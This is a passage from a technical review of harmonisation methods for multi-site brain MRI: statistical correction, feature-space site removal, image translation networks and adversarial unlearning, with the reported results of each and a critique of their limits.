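Yang and colleagues describe Neuroharmony, which needs no training scans from a new site. Its developers ran ComBat on many known sites, measured 64 properties of each image, including noise, contrast, blur and signs of motion, and trained a random forest to predict ComBat's corrections from these properties. The forest can estimate a correction for a single scan from an unknown scanner. It can also pick up biological differences, because older people move more, which blurs their scans.

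A different problem arises when the model's target is one of the covariates. To correct a test person's measurement, ComBat needs that person's X, and if X contains age, the true age enters the data from which the model will predict age. Rearranging the formula shows how much of it enters:

corrected y = (y − γ) / δ + (1 − 1/δ) × (α + Xβ).

If δ is 1, the last term disappears and only the shift remains. If δ is 1.25, the corrected thickness contains a fifth of the thickness expected for the person's true age. This could make the age errors that Marzi and colleagues report slightly too low, in both orders. The problem is more serious for a disease classifier, because a clinic does not know the diagnosis it wants to predict.

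Omitting the target from X avoids this but can remove the signal. *Neurofind* describes a tool for assessing individual patients that uses two versions of Neuroharmony. Its developers trained one with age and sex as covariates, to detect unusual brain measurements. They omitted age from the other, which was used to predict brain age, and trained it with sex alone. If the training sites differed in average age, this second version learned to remove some of the effect of ageing. Using training sites whose participants had similar ages would reduce the loss.

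### Removing site from frozen features

A frozen encoder produces hundreds of features, and site information is usually spread over many of them. Three methods from other areas of machine learning treat the features as points in space and remove or align the directions that reveal the site.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) starts with a linear classifier for site. If the classifier separates two sites by the weighted sum w·z of a person's features z, INLP replaces z with

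z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w.

For w = (1, 1) and z = (3, 1), the result is (1, −1). The weighted sum is now 0 for every subject, so this classifier can no longer separate the sites. With more than two sites, the classifier has several weight vectors, and INLP removes all their directions. INLP then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats this until site prediction fails or the user stops it.

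LEACE reaches the same goal in a single calculation. A linear classifier cannot predict the site better than guessing if every site has the same average feature vector. LEACE finds the directions in which these averages differ, accounting for correlations between features, and removes them while changing the features as little as possible. For 16 datasets, it removes at most 15 directions.

CORAL aligns datasets without deleting any directions. It subtracts a dataset's average, transforms the features to be uncorrelated with equal spread, and then gives them the average and covariance of the training data. Covariance measures how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. Like ComBat, CORAL needs scans from the new site. INLP and LEACE apply the same operation to every scan, so they can process a scan of unknown origin, but they also delete any anatomical information in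 the directions they remove.

None of the three methods has a term like Xβ to preserve the effects of age or diagnosis. If one site scanned children and another scanned pensioners, the site classifier can use signs of ageing to tell the sites apart, and INLP will remove them.

### Rahbar's removal experiment

Rahbar removed site information from frozen SwinUNETR features of ABIDE scans. At the encoder's last stage, INLP lowered the chance-corrected site score from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to 0. To see whether the removal helped at new sites, Rahbar held out each site in turn, trained classifiers on the other sites, and tested them on the held-out site.

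Balanced accuracy for predicting sex was 0.580 without site removal, 0.616 after ComBat and 0.626 after INLP, but these gains were not statistically significant. ComBat did better than INLP for autism diagnosis, which was linked to site in these data. Rahbar's version of ComBat kept the target as a covariate, so it could protect diagnostic information that INLP removed along with site. If the correction also used the test participants' diagnoses, the comparison unfairly favours ComBat.

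Removing site directions had a very different effect on segmentation. Rahbar attached a decoder to the frozen encoder, trained it at two sites to reproduce SynthSeg's outlines, and tested it at four others, where the average Dice score was 0.84. Removing the site directions from all five encoder stages lowered the score to 0.18, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. The drop varied greatly between brain structures.

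| Structure | Dice before removal | Dice after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral white matter | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Cerebral cortex | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Cerebellar cortex | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Brainstem | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Thalamus | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Hippocampus | 0.83 | 0.004 |

Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry site information also carry anatomical information. The result shows that the decoder relied on these directions, but it may overstate how much anatomical information was lost. Rahbar trained the decoder on the original features and removed the site directions afterwards, so the decoder could not adapt to the remaining features. The random directions are also an imperfect control. Site directions reflect brightness and contrast, so they probably account for much more of the variation in the features than random directions do, and removing them changes the decoder's input more. Retraining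 the decoder on the cleaned features would show how much of the loss is permanent.

Removing site from the last stage alone changed Dice by only about 0.00002. The decoder also receives the outputs of the earlier stages through skip connections, which apparently supplied the detail it needed. There was also little reason to remove site, because the decoder already worked well at the four new sites.

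### Removal across 17 datasets

Luu and Tuchinov tested removing site effects on the task of recognising the type of scan in an unseen dataset, which had failed in their leave-one-dataset-out experiment. They applied four methods to all eight sets of features: INLP, LEACE, CORAL and adversarial training, which trains a network to hide the source dataset. The table gives the balanced accuracy on unseen datasets for the first three methods.

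| Features | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Untrained network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| MedicalNet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

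None of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved accuracy, and seven significantly lowered it, even though the methods removed dataset signal. Within the training data, LEACE cut the accuracy of dataset prediction from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26 for the seven neural networks, and CORAL cut it to 0.11 or less. INLP removed less of the signal, partly because Luu and Tuchinov discarded any step that lowered scan-type accuracy by more than five percentage points.

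LEACE also removed information about the scan type. Within the training data, accuracy at predicting scan type fell by 0.14 to 0.24 for the neural networks, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 after removing 15 random directions. Luu and Tuchinov attribute this loss to the inconsistent directions they had found. If the direction that separates scan types varies between datasets, the differences between scan types also help to identify the dataset, so removing the dataset signal removes them too.

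The uneven mix of scan types probably also contributed. Six of the 17 datasets contain only ordinary T1-weighted scans, so their average features differ from those of the mixed datasets partly because of scan type. LEACE cannot distinguish this difference from a site effect and would remove it even if scan type affected the features in the same way in every dataset. Repeating the test with the same mix of scan types in every dataset would separate the two explanations.

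CORAL cannot correct a difference in direction. In the earlier example of a dataset rotated by 90°, CORAL would stretch the new dataset along the first feature and compress it along the second until the overall spreads matched the training data. The scan types would still differ only in the second feature, and by less than before, so the probe would do no better than guessing.

Alignment can help when the problem is a shift. For predicting sex from the simple image statistics, CORAL raised the balanced accuracy on unseen datasets from 0.51 to 0.65. Centring alone, which subtracts each dataset's average, raised it to 0.61, so most of the gain came from correcting the shift. Aligning the features to the wrong dataset gave only 0.52. CORAL produced no significant gain for the neural networks' features, and LEACE did not help with any set of features. Developers can run the centring test on labelled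 datasets they already have to find out whether alignment is worth trying.

Changing the encoder helped more than any correction. Apart from 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, no set of features exceeded 0.57 for scan type after correction, while 3DINO reached 0.72 without correction. INLP could also remove more dataset information from 3DINO's features than from any other encoder's without losing much scan-type accuracy. It lowered 3DINO's dataset accuracy from 0.95 to 0.67 and its scan-type accuracy only from 0.95 to 0.90.

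### Why the two papers give different causes

Rahbar found that removing site effects did not improve classification at new sites, and suggests that the averaged features contained too little clinical information for any correction to help. Luu and Tuchinov also found no improvement, but they reject this explanation because their features identified scan type well within each dataset.

Their result shows that a lack of information cannot be the only reason removal fails. Rahbar's explanation may still hold for ABIDE, because the features predicted Rahbar's targets, sex and autism, only weakly even when the training and test people came from the same sites. Weak features may therefore limit Rahbar's classifiers, while inconsistent directions may limit the scan-type probe. Measuring how consistent the directions for sex and autism are across the ABIDE sites would show whether inconsistent directions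 also limit Rahbar's classifiers.

According to the papers, some feature directions encode both site and content. The site label is therefore a poor basis for correction, because it reflects every difference between the people scanned at two sites, including anatomical ones.

### Learning the correction from paired scans

Paired scans, taken of the same person on different scanners, give a better estimate of the scanner effect because they differ only in the scanning. In the example with 13- and 70-year-olds, suppose several adults were scanned on both scanners and their cortex measured 0.1 mm thicker on the first. The remaining 0.5 mm, or 0.009 mm per year, would then be due to ageing, if the scanners differ by the same amount for adolescents and old people.

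FEATMAP (2026) applies this idea to foundation models. It learns a transformation from paired data that differ in only one condition, then applies it to the features of other scans without retraining the encoder. The University of Chicago's *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment* reports that, in a test on brain MRI scans, FEATMAP made features from two field strengths more similar and improved performance on later tasks. The description promotes the university's own invention and gives no accuracy figures, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not how large the benefit is. Luu and Tuchinov also cite FEATMAP as a successful correction and attribute its success to the paired scans.

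*Transfer learning by feature-space transformation* describes an older method that uses unlabelled scans of one or more people scanned with both the training and test protocols. For each voxel in the training data, the method finds the most similar voxels in the paired scans, looks up how their features changed between protocols, and applies the median change. A classifier trained on the transformed voxels then outlines the hippocampus. On one dataset, the average Dice score rose from 0.73 to 0.80. On another, with smaller differences between scanners, it rose from 0.79 to 0.84 with many labelled examples but only from 0.74 to 0.75 with few.

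These results come from one structure and hand-designed features, so they may not carry over to a foundation model. But the correction needed no labels from the new scanner, and it improved accuracy where methods that used only the source of each scan mostly had not.

Public collections rarely contain paired scans, and a correction learned for one pair of scanners may not work for a third. ON-Harmony could provide paired scans for several 3 T scanners, but its volunteers are healthy and mostly young, so any correction learned from them would need testing on older patients before a dementia clinic could rely on it.

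## Translating images to a common scanner appearance

ComBat, INLP and the other methods described so far correct measurements or features. Image translation changes the scan itself, so that an image from one scanner looks as if it came from another. Any software can then process the corrected scan, and a radiologist can inspect it. However, the translation network may also introduce errors in the brain's anatomy.

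Some networks directly convert images from one site to the appearance of another site's images. Others split a scan into an anatomy map and a contrast code, then combine the anatomy map with the contrast code of a different scanner.

### Mapping one site's images to another's

The safest training data are paired scans, in which the same person has an image from both the source and the target scanner. DeepHarmony trains on such pairs by comparing each translated image with the same person's real target image, so any change to the anatomy raises the loss. *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements* tested DeepHarmony and reports that eight people can be enough to train it. The network works on two-dimensional slices, and each scan supplies many. However, few hospitals can send even eight people to both scanners.

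CycleGAN needs only a collection of scans from each site, and the people can be different. It has two generators, G, which translates from site A to site B, and F, which translates back. Each site also has a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real scans from translated ones. Training combines two losses:

- The adversarial loss penalises a generator when the discriminator recognises its output. It makes the translated scans, as a group, look like scans from the target site.
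- The cycle-consistency loss is ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖, where x is a scan from A, y is a scan from B, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of absolute voxel differences. It makes the generators keep enough information to restore the original scan.

Neither loss compares G(x) with what scanner B would have recorded for that person. Suppose site A scanned older people, whose ventricles average 40 ml, and site B scanned younger people, whose ventricles average 20 ml. If G halves every ventricle and F doubles it, the translated ventricles match those at site B, and applying F after G restores every scan. Both losses are then low, even though G has erased half of each ventricle. The same problem arises if many patients at site B have tumours and nobody at site A does. G can match site B's scans by adding tumours, and F can match site A's by removing them.

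Like image networks, ComBat fails when age and site are confounded, but an image network's mistakes are harder to notice because its output can look like a normal scan. *IHF-Harmony* (2026) describes a network built from reversible steps, which allow it to reconstruct the original scan exactly. This prevents information loss but does not guarantee that the translated anatomy is correct, because a reversible change can still distort anatomy, for example by halving the size of a ventricle.

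### A CycleGAN tested on six datasets

*A three-dimensional deep learning model for inter-site harmonization of structural MR images* describes a CycleGAN that processes whole T1-weighted volumes. The researchers trained it on scans of 1,525 healthy adults from six scanners. They chose one scanner as the reference because its 309 participants ranged in age from 20 to 86. They trained a separate model to translate scans from each of the other five sites to the reference scanner's appearance, so adding a site requires training another model.

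Mean ages at the six sites ranged from 30 to 70. To keep the generators from altering signs of ageing, the researchers sampled the training scans so that the two sites in each translation had the same age distribution at every step. Without this matching, the translated scans lost much of their age-related variation. Matching works only where the sites' ages overlap, and it cannot balance unrecorded characteristics. The researchers also applied the original brain mask to every output, which preserves the brain's outer boundary but still lets the ventricles change.

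A brain-age model trained on original scans from all six sites had an error of 4.48 years, and one trained on translated scans had an error of 3.91 years. The test scans came from the same six sites, so this result does not show how either model would perform at a new hospital.

The researchers also trained a brain-age model on the reference site alone. Translation lowered its error at four of the other sites but raised it at the fifth, where the mean age was 30. They suspect that this site's scanner had made the model underestimate age, cancelling its tendency to overestimate the age of young people. If so, translation removed the scanner effect and left the age bias, so a larger error after translation does not prove that the translation failed.

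Another 75 people had been scanned on two of the scanners within three months. The researchers compared each person's two scans using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.952 before translation, 0.953 after translation in one direction and 0.950 in the other. The two scanners already produced similar images, so translation could do little to raise the SSIM. A CycleGAN that worked on slices did worse, lowering the SSIM to 0.941 and 0.945.

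A neuroradiologist rated 60 scans before and after translation without knowing which was which. The two sets of ratings agreed well on atrophy, ventricle size and small fluid-filled spaces around blood vessels. Because everyone in the study was healthy, the ratings cannot show whether translation would preserve lesions.

### Separating anatomy from contrast

HACA3 has three encoders, which extract a scan's anatomy, contrast and level of artifacts. To harmonise a scan, a decoder combines the scan's anatomy with the contrast of a target image, which can show a different person. One trained model can therefore harmonise images from many scanners.

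Training relies on sessions in which a person had several types of image. A T1-weighted and a T2-weighted scan of one person share their anatomy but differ in contrast, so they show the network what to separate without anyone having to travel between sites. For a small patch at position i, with features zᵢ in one anatomy map and zᵢ′ in the other, the anatomy loss is

−log [ e^(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σₖ e^(sim(zᵢ, zₖ′)/τ) ],

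where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all patch positions k, and the constant τ sets how strictly the loss treats near matches. The loss is low when a patch resembles the patch at the same position in the other map more than it resembles any other patch. It does not force the two maps to be identical, since each type of image shows some tissue differences that the other does not.

Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, present HACA3+, an improved version of HACA3. They trained it on 996 people and 132 scanners at 64 sites, compared with 210 people and 21 scanners for HACA3. They also retrained the artifact encoder on simulated artifacts of varying severity, with a loss that penalises it unless a degraded scan scores worse than a clean one by a sufficient margin. The new version can also fill in parts of the head that a scan cuts off,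 using the person's other images. If no image shows the missing part, HACA3+ leaves it empty to avoid generating false anatomy.

One of their tests used scans of a healthy man who had been imaged on 116 scanners. The table gives the standard deviation of his regional brain volumes as a percentage of their mean.

| Region | Original | HACA3 | HACA3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral white matter | 6.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
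| Cerebral grey matter | 5.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Thalamus | 3.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Brainstem | 4.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Ventricles | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Both versions made his measurements much more consistent, with no significant differences between the versions. They also performed similarly on 14 travelling subjects, nine with multiple sclerosis, and on five other people each scanned on three or four scanners. HACA3+ was significantly better on artificially cropped scans. It also reproduced the target scans more closely on the travelling-subject dataset ON-Harmony. Hays and colleagues attribute this closer match to the larger training set.

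Consistent results across scans of one man cannot show that the model preserves differences between people. For example, a network that turned every scan into the same average brain would score 0% in every row. Most people in the new training data have multiple sclerosis, and Hays and colleagues have not tested the model on other diseases.

### Using scan metadata: MR-CLIP and DIST-CLIP

Every clinical scan has a file header that lists settings such as the scanner model, TR and TE. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) uses these headers to train a network to represent image contrast. The data were 169,634 volumes from 40,005 patients at two London hospital trusts.

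The method first trains MR-CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for a sentence listing the scan settings. The scans are sorted into 1,415 groups, each with nearly the same settings. A contrastive loss pulls images and sentences from the same group together and pushes those from different groups apart. Since each group contains different people and different slices, the image encoder can lower the loss only by ignoring anatomy and encoding how the scan was made.

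DIST-CLIP uses the frozen MR-CLIP encoders to get a contrast code and a second network to produce the anatomy map. A decoder then combines the two. The user can specify the target with a reference image or just a list of settings. The researchers had data from 8,466 people with at least two types of image from one session. They used six losses to train DIST-CLIP on data from some of these people and kept others for testing.

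| Loss | What it compares | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The output and the person's real target image, voxel by voxel | Correct brightness at each position |
| Perceptual | Features of these two images in a pretrained network | Similar edges and textures |
| Adversarial | Patches of real and generated images | Realistic local detail |
| Anatomy | Patches of the source and target anatomy maps, as in HACA3 | The same structure in both maps |
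| Global style | The output's contrast code and the requested code | The requested appearance |
| Direction | The change in the image code and the change in the settings code | A change of the requested kind |

The reconstruction loss has by far the largest weight, and it protects anatomy because the target is a real scan of the same person. But the T1-weighted and T2-weighted images from a session normally come from one scanner, so pairing them trains the decoder on how the two image types differ. The decoder has to learn how scanners differ mainly from the contrast codes.

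Avci and colleagues tested DIST-CLIP on FLAIR scans of ten ON-Harmony volunteers. They trained one network to recognise the scanning site and another to predict age, leaving out one person at a time for testing. They compared DIST-CLIP with HACA3 and with TUMSyn, another model that uses metadata.

| Images | Site accuracy | Age error (MAE, years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 8.80 |
| DIST-CLIP | 0.42 | 8.89 |
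| TUMSyn | 0.45 | 8.96 |
| HACA3 | 0.78 | 9.13 |

DIST-CLIP removed much of the site information, while HACA3 removed almost none. The nearly unchanged age error is weak evidence that translation preserved anatomy. ON-Harmony volunteers are between 18 and 55. If the ages of these ten were evenly spread over that range, guessing the middle age for everyone would give an error of about 9.3 years. The age model did only slightly better than this on the original scans, so translation could have erased most signs of age without raising the error much.

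The separation of anatomy from contrast is also incomplete. In ON-Harmony, differences between scanners accounted for 13.7% of the variance in the original images, 11.0% in the anatomy maps and 8.2% in the harmonised images. In ADNI, a linear probe identified the acquisition protocol with a balanced accuracy of 0.43 from the anatomy maps and 0.70 from the contrast code.

Avci and colleagues trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease in 1,042 ADNI participants scanned on Siemens machines and tested them on 260 scanned on GE machines. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with the original scans and 0.65 with the anatomy maps, which was not a significant difference. Only 39 people in the GE group had Alzheimer's disease, so correctly identifying four more of them would produce this gain. Within the Siemens group, the anatomy maps improved accuracy significantly, by about 12%. The maps may therefore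 make the disease easier to learn in general, whether or not they also reduce dependence on the scanner.

### Comparisons with ComBat

Image translation takes far more work than ComBat, which adjusts the average and spread of each measurement by site. *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements* compared the two approaches using people who each had an MPRAGE and a gradient-echo (GRE) T1-weighted scan in one session on one scanner. The two image-translation methods, DeepHarmony and HACA3, made all the scans look like MPRAGE. The researchers trained ComBat and DeepHarmony on 12 people and tested them on 27 others. They used the published HACA3 model without training it on these sequences.

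The researchers also simulated shrinkage of the hippocampus in the MPRAGE scans, as if each person had developed atrophy between a first scan with GRE and a second with MPRAGE. The last column gives the measured shrinkage in standard deviations, which was 6.39 when both scans were MPRAGE.

| Method | Average volume difference between sequences | Average ICC | Lowest ICC | Hippocampal shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
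| None | 9.1% | 0.82 | 0.05 | 2.54 |
| ComBat | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| DeepHarmony | 3.6% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 3.33 |
| HACA3 | 1.5% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5.69 |

HACA3 gave the most consistent volumes and the closest estimate of the true atrophy. Its high ICCs also show that it preserved the differences between people. When the researchers fitted ComBat directly to the test scans, it removed all of the atrophy. All the GRE scans came from before the atrophy and all the MPRAGE scans from after it, so ComBat treated the atrophy as an effect of the sequence.

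The advantage of HACA3 depends on the target and on the segmentation software. With GRE as the target, its average volume difference was 4.3%. The main results used FreeSurfer, a standard segmentation program that works best on MPRAGE. When the researchers segmented the original scans with SynthSeg instead, the difference averaged 2.3% over the same 11 regions. This is smaller than the difference DeepHarmony achieved with FreeSurfer, and it doesn't require altering the images. Significant differences remained in eight regions, so the researchers conclude that SynthSeg does not remove the need for harmonisation. Still, a study that needs only volumes should probably try SynthSeg first.

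ComBat did better in a study of real differences between sites. In *Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging*, Scholten, McMaster and colleagues (2026) examined 131 people aged 7 to 21, about half of whom had been exposed to alcohol before birth. The scans came from a GE scanner before and after an upgrade and from a Siemens scanner. Seven of ten regional volumes differed significantly between these three sources after adjustment for age, sex, exposure and head size. ComBat removed all seven differences. HACA3 made the images look more alike, but significant differences remained in the same seven regions. ComBat removed these remaining differences when applied after HACA3.

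Part of the right superior frontal gyrus was smaller in the exposed group, by 837 mm³ before harmonisation and 792 mm³ after ComBat. Both differences were significant. After HACA3, the difference was 772 mm³ and no longer significant (p = 0.17). The estimate was only 8% smaller than before harmonisation, so the loss of significance seems to be due more to HACA3 making the measurements noisier than to it removing the effect. Scholten and colleagues point out that the published version of HACA3 was trained only on adults.

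The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the 2025 comparison, ComBat removed the average difference between sequences in every region except the ventricles, but it left the disagreement for individual people almost unchanged. HACA3 greatly reduced the individual disagreement but left small average differences in several regions. Scholten and colleagues tested for differences between site averages, which ComBat equalises, and they appear to have fitted ComBat to the same scans they tested. Applying ComBat after HACA3 can therefore help. In the 2025 comparison, this lowered the difference in cortical grey matter from 1.6% to 0.6%, though other regions hardly changed.

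Geometric distortion may also have contributed to HACA3's weaker result in the second study. The 2025 comparison used one scanner, so both scans had nearly the same distortions. HACA3 and DeepHarmony do not correct distortion, but ComBat can remove its average effect on a volume.

### Checking for invented or erased anatomy

Yang and colleagues call for standard benchmarks for harmonisation. Until those exist, a developer has to combine several checks, because each can miss errors that another would catch.

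**Travelling subjects**, people scanned on more than one scanner, make it possible to compare a translated scan with the same person's real scan from the target scanner. The original scan should be compared too, because translation can make the match worse. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods this way on two people scanned at eight sites. For T1-weighted images, the original scans had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.930 with the target scans. HACA3 lowered it to 0.852 and a three-dimensional CycleGAN to 0.881. Only the paper's own method, MMH, raised it, to 0.938. MMH is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, and it receives a map of the original scan's edges to keep the anatomy in place.

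**Lesion segmentation.** Scans of healthy travellers cannot show whether translation preserves signs of disease, so Avci and colleagues used scans of 60 people from three hospitals on which experts had outlined white matter hyperintensities, bright spots on FLAIR images that are common in old age. They trained a segmentation network on one hospital's original scans and applied it to another hospital's scans before and after translation. If translation erases lesions or adds false ones, the network's overlap with the experts' outlines falls. Overlap generally stayed the same or rose with DIST-CLIP, but fell substantially with HACA3 and TUMSyn for several pairs of hospitals.

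This test used a version of DIST-CLIP without the network that produces the anatomy map, so it did not directly evaluate the version that reduced site accuracy to 0.42. Avci and colleagues warn that harmonisation may treat signs of disease as scanner style.

**Age prediction before and after translation**

Wu, Sun and colleagues translated 757 OpenBHB scans from 58 sites to the style of a single site. They passed the scans through an untrained network and trained simple models on the resulting features to predict site and age.

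| Images | Site (balanced accuracy) | Age error (MAE, years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 5.30 |
| CycleGAN | 42.5% | 6.63 |
| Plain diffusion model | 16.6% | 5.33 |
| MMH | 15.3% | 5.22 |

CycleGAN made site easier to identify and age harder to predict. The two diffusion models left the age error almost unchanged and halved the site score, which was still far above the chance level of 1.7%. The plain diffusion model scored almost as well as MMH on these two measures, but it significantly weakened the correlation between age and the share of grey matter in the head, which suggests that it altered the anatomy. Comparing tissue volumes before and after translation can therefore reveal damage that an age model misses.

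A stronger correlation with age is harder to interpret. HACA3 strengthened it significantly, and Wu, Sun and colleagues count this as a sign of altered anatomy. The researchers who built the six-dataset CycleGAN count a much smaller change, from −0.816 to −0.821, as evidence of success. Removing scanner noise would strengthen the correlation, but so would a network that makes each brain look more typical for its age. Travelling subjects of different ages could distinguish these explanations, because their real scans from the target scanner show how much grey matter each translated image should contain.

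## Training a network to ignore site

ComBat and image translation correct the data before the model receives them. A developer can instead change how the encoder learns, so that its features contain little information about the scanner. Luu and Tuchinov gained nothing from adversarial training on features from a frozen encoder, but a trainable encoder can learn new features that describe anatomy without describing the scanner.

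There are two main ways to train a network to ignore site. Adversarial unlearning uses site labels and penalises features from which a classifier can predict the site. Contrastive learning arranges scans by age and needs no site labels.

### Adversarial unlearning

Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, adapted a method that had earlier removed unwanted information from face-recognition networks. Their network has three parts. The encoder turns a scan into features, the task head predicts the target (such as age) from the features, and a site classifier predicts the scanner from the same features. Training makes three updates for every batch of scans:

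1. Update the encoder and the task head to lower the error on the task.
2. Update only the site classifier, to make it as good as possible at naming the scanner.
3. Update only the encoder, to lower the confusion loss.

If there are N sites and the classifier gives site n the probability pₙ, the confusion loss for one scan is

−(1/N) Σₙ log pₙ.

This loss is lowest when the site classifier gives each of the N sites the same probability, 1/N. An older method, gradient reversal, instead trains the encoder to make the site classifier's error as large as possible. The table compares the two goals for a scan from one of two sites.

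| Probability given to the true site | Confusion loss | Classifier's error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 |

Gradient reversal favours the last row, where the classifier is confidently wrong. But with two sites, a classifier that is always wrong reveals the site as clearly as one that is always right. When Dinsdale and colleagues tried gradient reversal on two datasets, the classifier's accuracy was 7.2%, so reversing its answers would have identified the scanner 92.8% of the time. The confusion loss avoids this problem because it is lowest in the middle row.

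The site classifier must work well before the encoder starts to confuse it, because a poor classifier would score near chance whatever the features contained. Dinsdale and colleagues therefore trained using only the first two updates until the task error stopped falling. They also put at least one scan from every dataset in each batch, which made training more stable. Unlearning raised the training time per batch from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds, but it doesn't increase the time a trained model needs to process a new scan.

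### Age prediction with unlearning

Dinsdale and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict age from brain scans, using 5,508 from UK Biobank, 813 from OASIS and 452 from Whitehall II, a British study of ageing. Each dataset came from a different Siemens scanner, and the OASIS scanner was 1.5 T. For unlearning, they calculated the age error separately for each dataset and weighted the three errors equally, so that UK Biobank would not dominate. They also tested this weighting without unlearning. The table gives errors in years for people in the same datasets whose scans were not used in training.

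| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall | Site accuracy (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Equal weights | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Equal weights and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Unlearning reduced site-classification accuracy to chance without greatly increasing age error. The lower errors on OASIS and Whitehall came almost entirely from the equal weights. Unlearning itself lowered the error by 0.17 years on UK Biobank and 0.06 years on Whitehall. The Whitehall test set had only 51 people, too few to measure such a small difference.

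Unlearning helped more clearly when the researchers cut all three training sets to 452 scans. The errors fell from 5.31 to 4.11 years on UK Biobank, from 5.80 to 4.10 on OASIS and from 3.50 to 3.11 on Whitehall. With datasets of equal size, the weighting should make little difference, so unlearning probably produced most of this gain. The network trained on all the available scans still did better.

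To see whether the features work on an unfamiliar scanner, the researchers also trained on two datasets and tested on the third.

| Training datasets | Test dataset | Ordinary | Equal weights | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, OASIS | Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |
| UK Biobank, Whitehall | OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| OASIS, Whitehall | UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |

In the first two rows, unlearning added almost nothing to the effect of the weights. The third row shows a large gain, but its last figure is surprising. A network trained on 1,265 scans from other scanners had the same error on UK Biobank, 3.38 years with a standard deviation of 2.64, as the network trained on those scans plus 5,508 from UK Biobank. This may be a coincidence or a mistake in the table, so someone should reproduce the result before developers rely on it.

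The method also worked with many small sites. On ABIDE data from 16 scanners, with 27 to 165 training scans each, unlearning lowered the accuracy of site prediction from 55.9% to 6.4%, close to the 6.25% expected by chance. The error in predicted age fell at every site except one, whose participants were much older than the rest.

The low site scores may understate how much site information remains in the features. For age prediction, Dinsdale and colleagues measured these scores by further training the classifier that the encoder had learned to confuse, while keeping the features fixed. A new classifier of a different type would be a stricter test.

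These experiments used no disease labels. *HarmonyTM* offers some evidence from patients. It describes a harmonisation method for models trained on data held at separate centres, and reports that the method reduced scanner information in the features and improved classification of Parkinson's disease. *Diffusion based multi-domain neuroimaging harmonization method with preservation of anatomical details* describes a method that combines unlearning with image translation by removing site information from the features that guide the image generator.

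### Unlearning in a segmentation network

Skip connections in segmentation networks such as the U-Net let site information bypass the bottleneck, the network's narrowest layer, so removing site information at the bottleneck may not be enough. Dinsdale and colleagues tested this with a U-Net that outlined grey matter, white matter and CSF in UK Biobank and OASIS scans. They attached the site classifier at the bottleneck, at the last convolutional layer, or at both.

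| Training | Dice, UK Biobank | Dice, OASIS | Site accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, UK Biobank only | 0.910 | 0.836 | – |
| Ordinary, OASIS only | 0.874 | 0.917 | – |
| Ordinary, both datasets | 0.906 | 0.915 | 100% |
| Unlearning at the bottleneck | 0.871 | 0.882 | 100% |
| Unlearning at the last layer | 0.910 | 0.916 | 51% |
| Unlearning at both | 0.903 | 0.912 | 55% |

Unlearning at the bottleneck made segmentation worse and left site fully predictable at the last layer. Unlearning at the last layer removed the site information but hardly changed the Dice scores, because ordinary training on both datasets already worked well.

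In Rahbar's experiment, by contrast, removing site directions from every stage of a trained encoder ruined segmentation. Rahbar's decoder could not adapt, whereas here the whole network kept training on segmentation while it lost site information. Site and anatomy may therefore be easier to separate during training than afterwards, although the two experiments also differ in data and architecture.

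Unlearning improved segmentation most when few OASIS scans had outlines, and it helped even when none did. The second and third updates need only the name of the scanner, so they can use scans without outlines. The reference outlines came from a standard program, FSL FAST, so the Dice scores measure agreement with that program rather than with a human expert.

### Contrastive learning with age as the label

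The contrastive training behind BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR treats only altered versions of the same scan as similar. With diagnoses as labels, all scans from the same class count as similar. Age has no such classes, because a 30-year-old is close to a 31-year-old, less close to a 35-year-old and far from a 60-year-old. Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Regression in Multi-Site Brain Age Prediction*, therefore gave each pair of scans a weight. If the reference scan, called the anchor, comes from a person of age y, the weight of scan k is

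wₖ = e^(−(y − yₖ)² / 2σ²),

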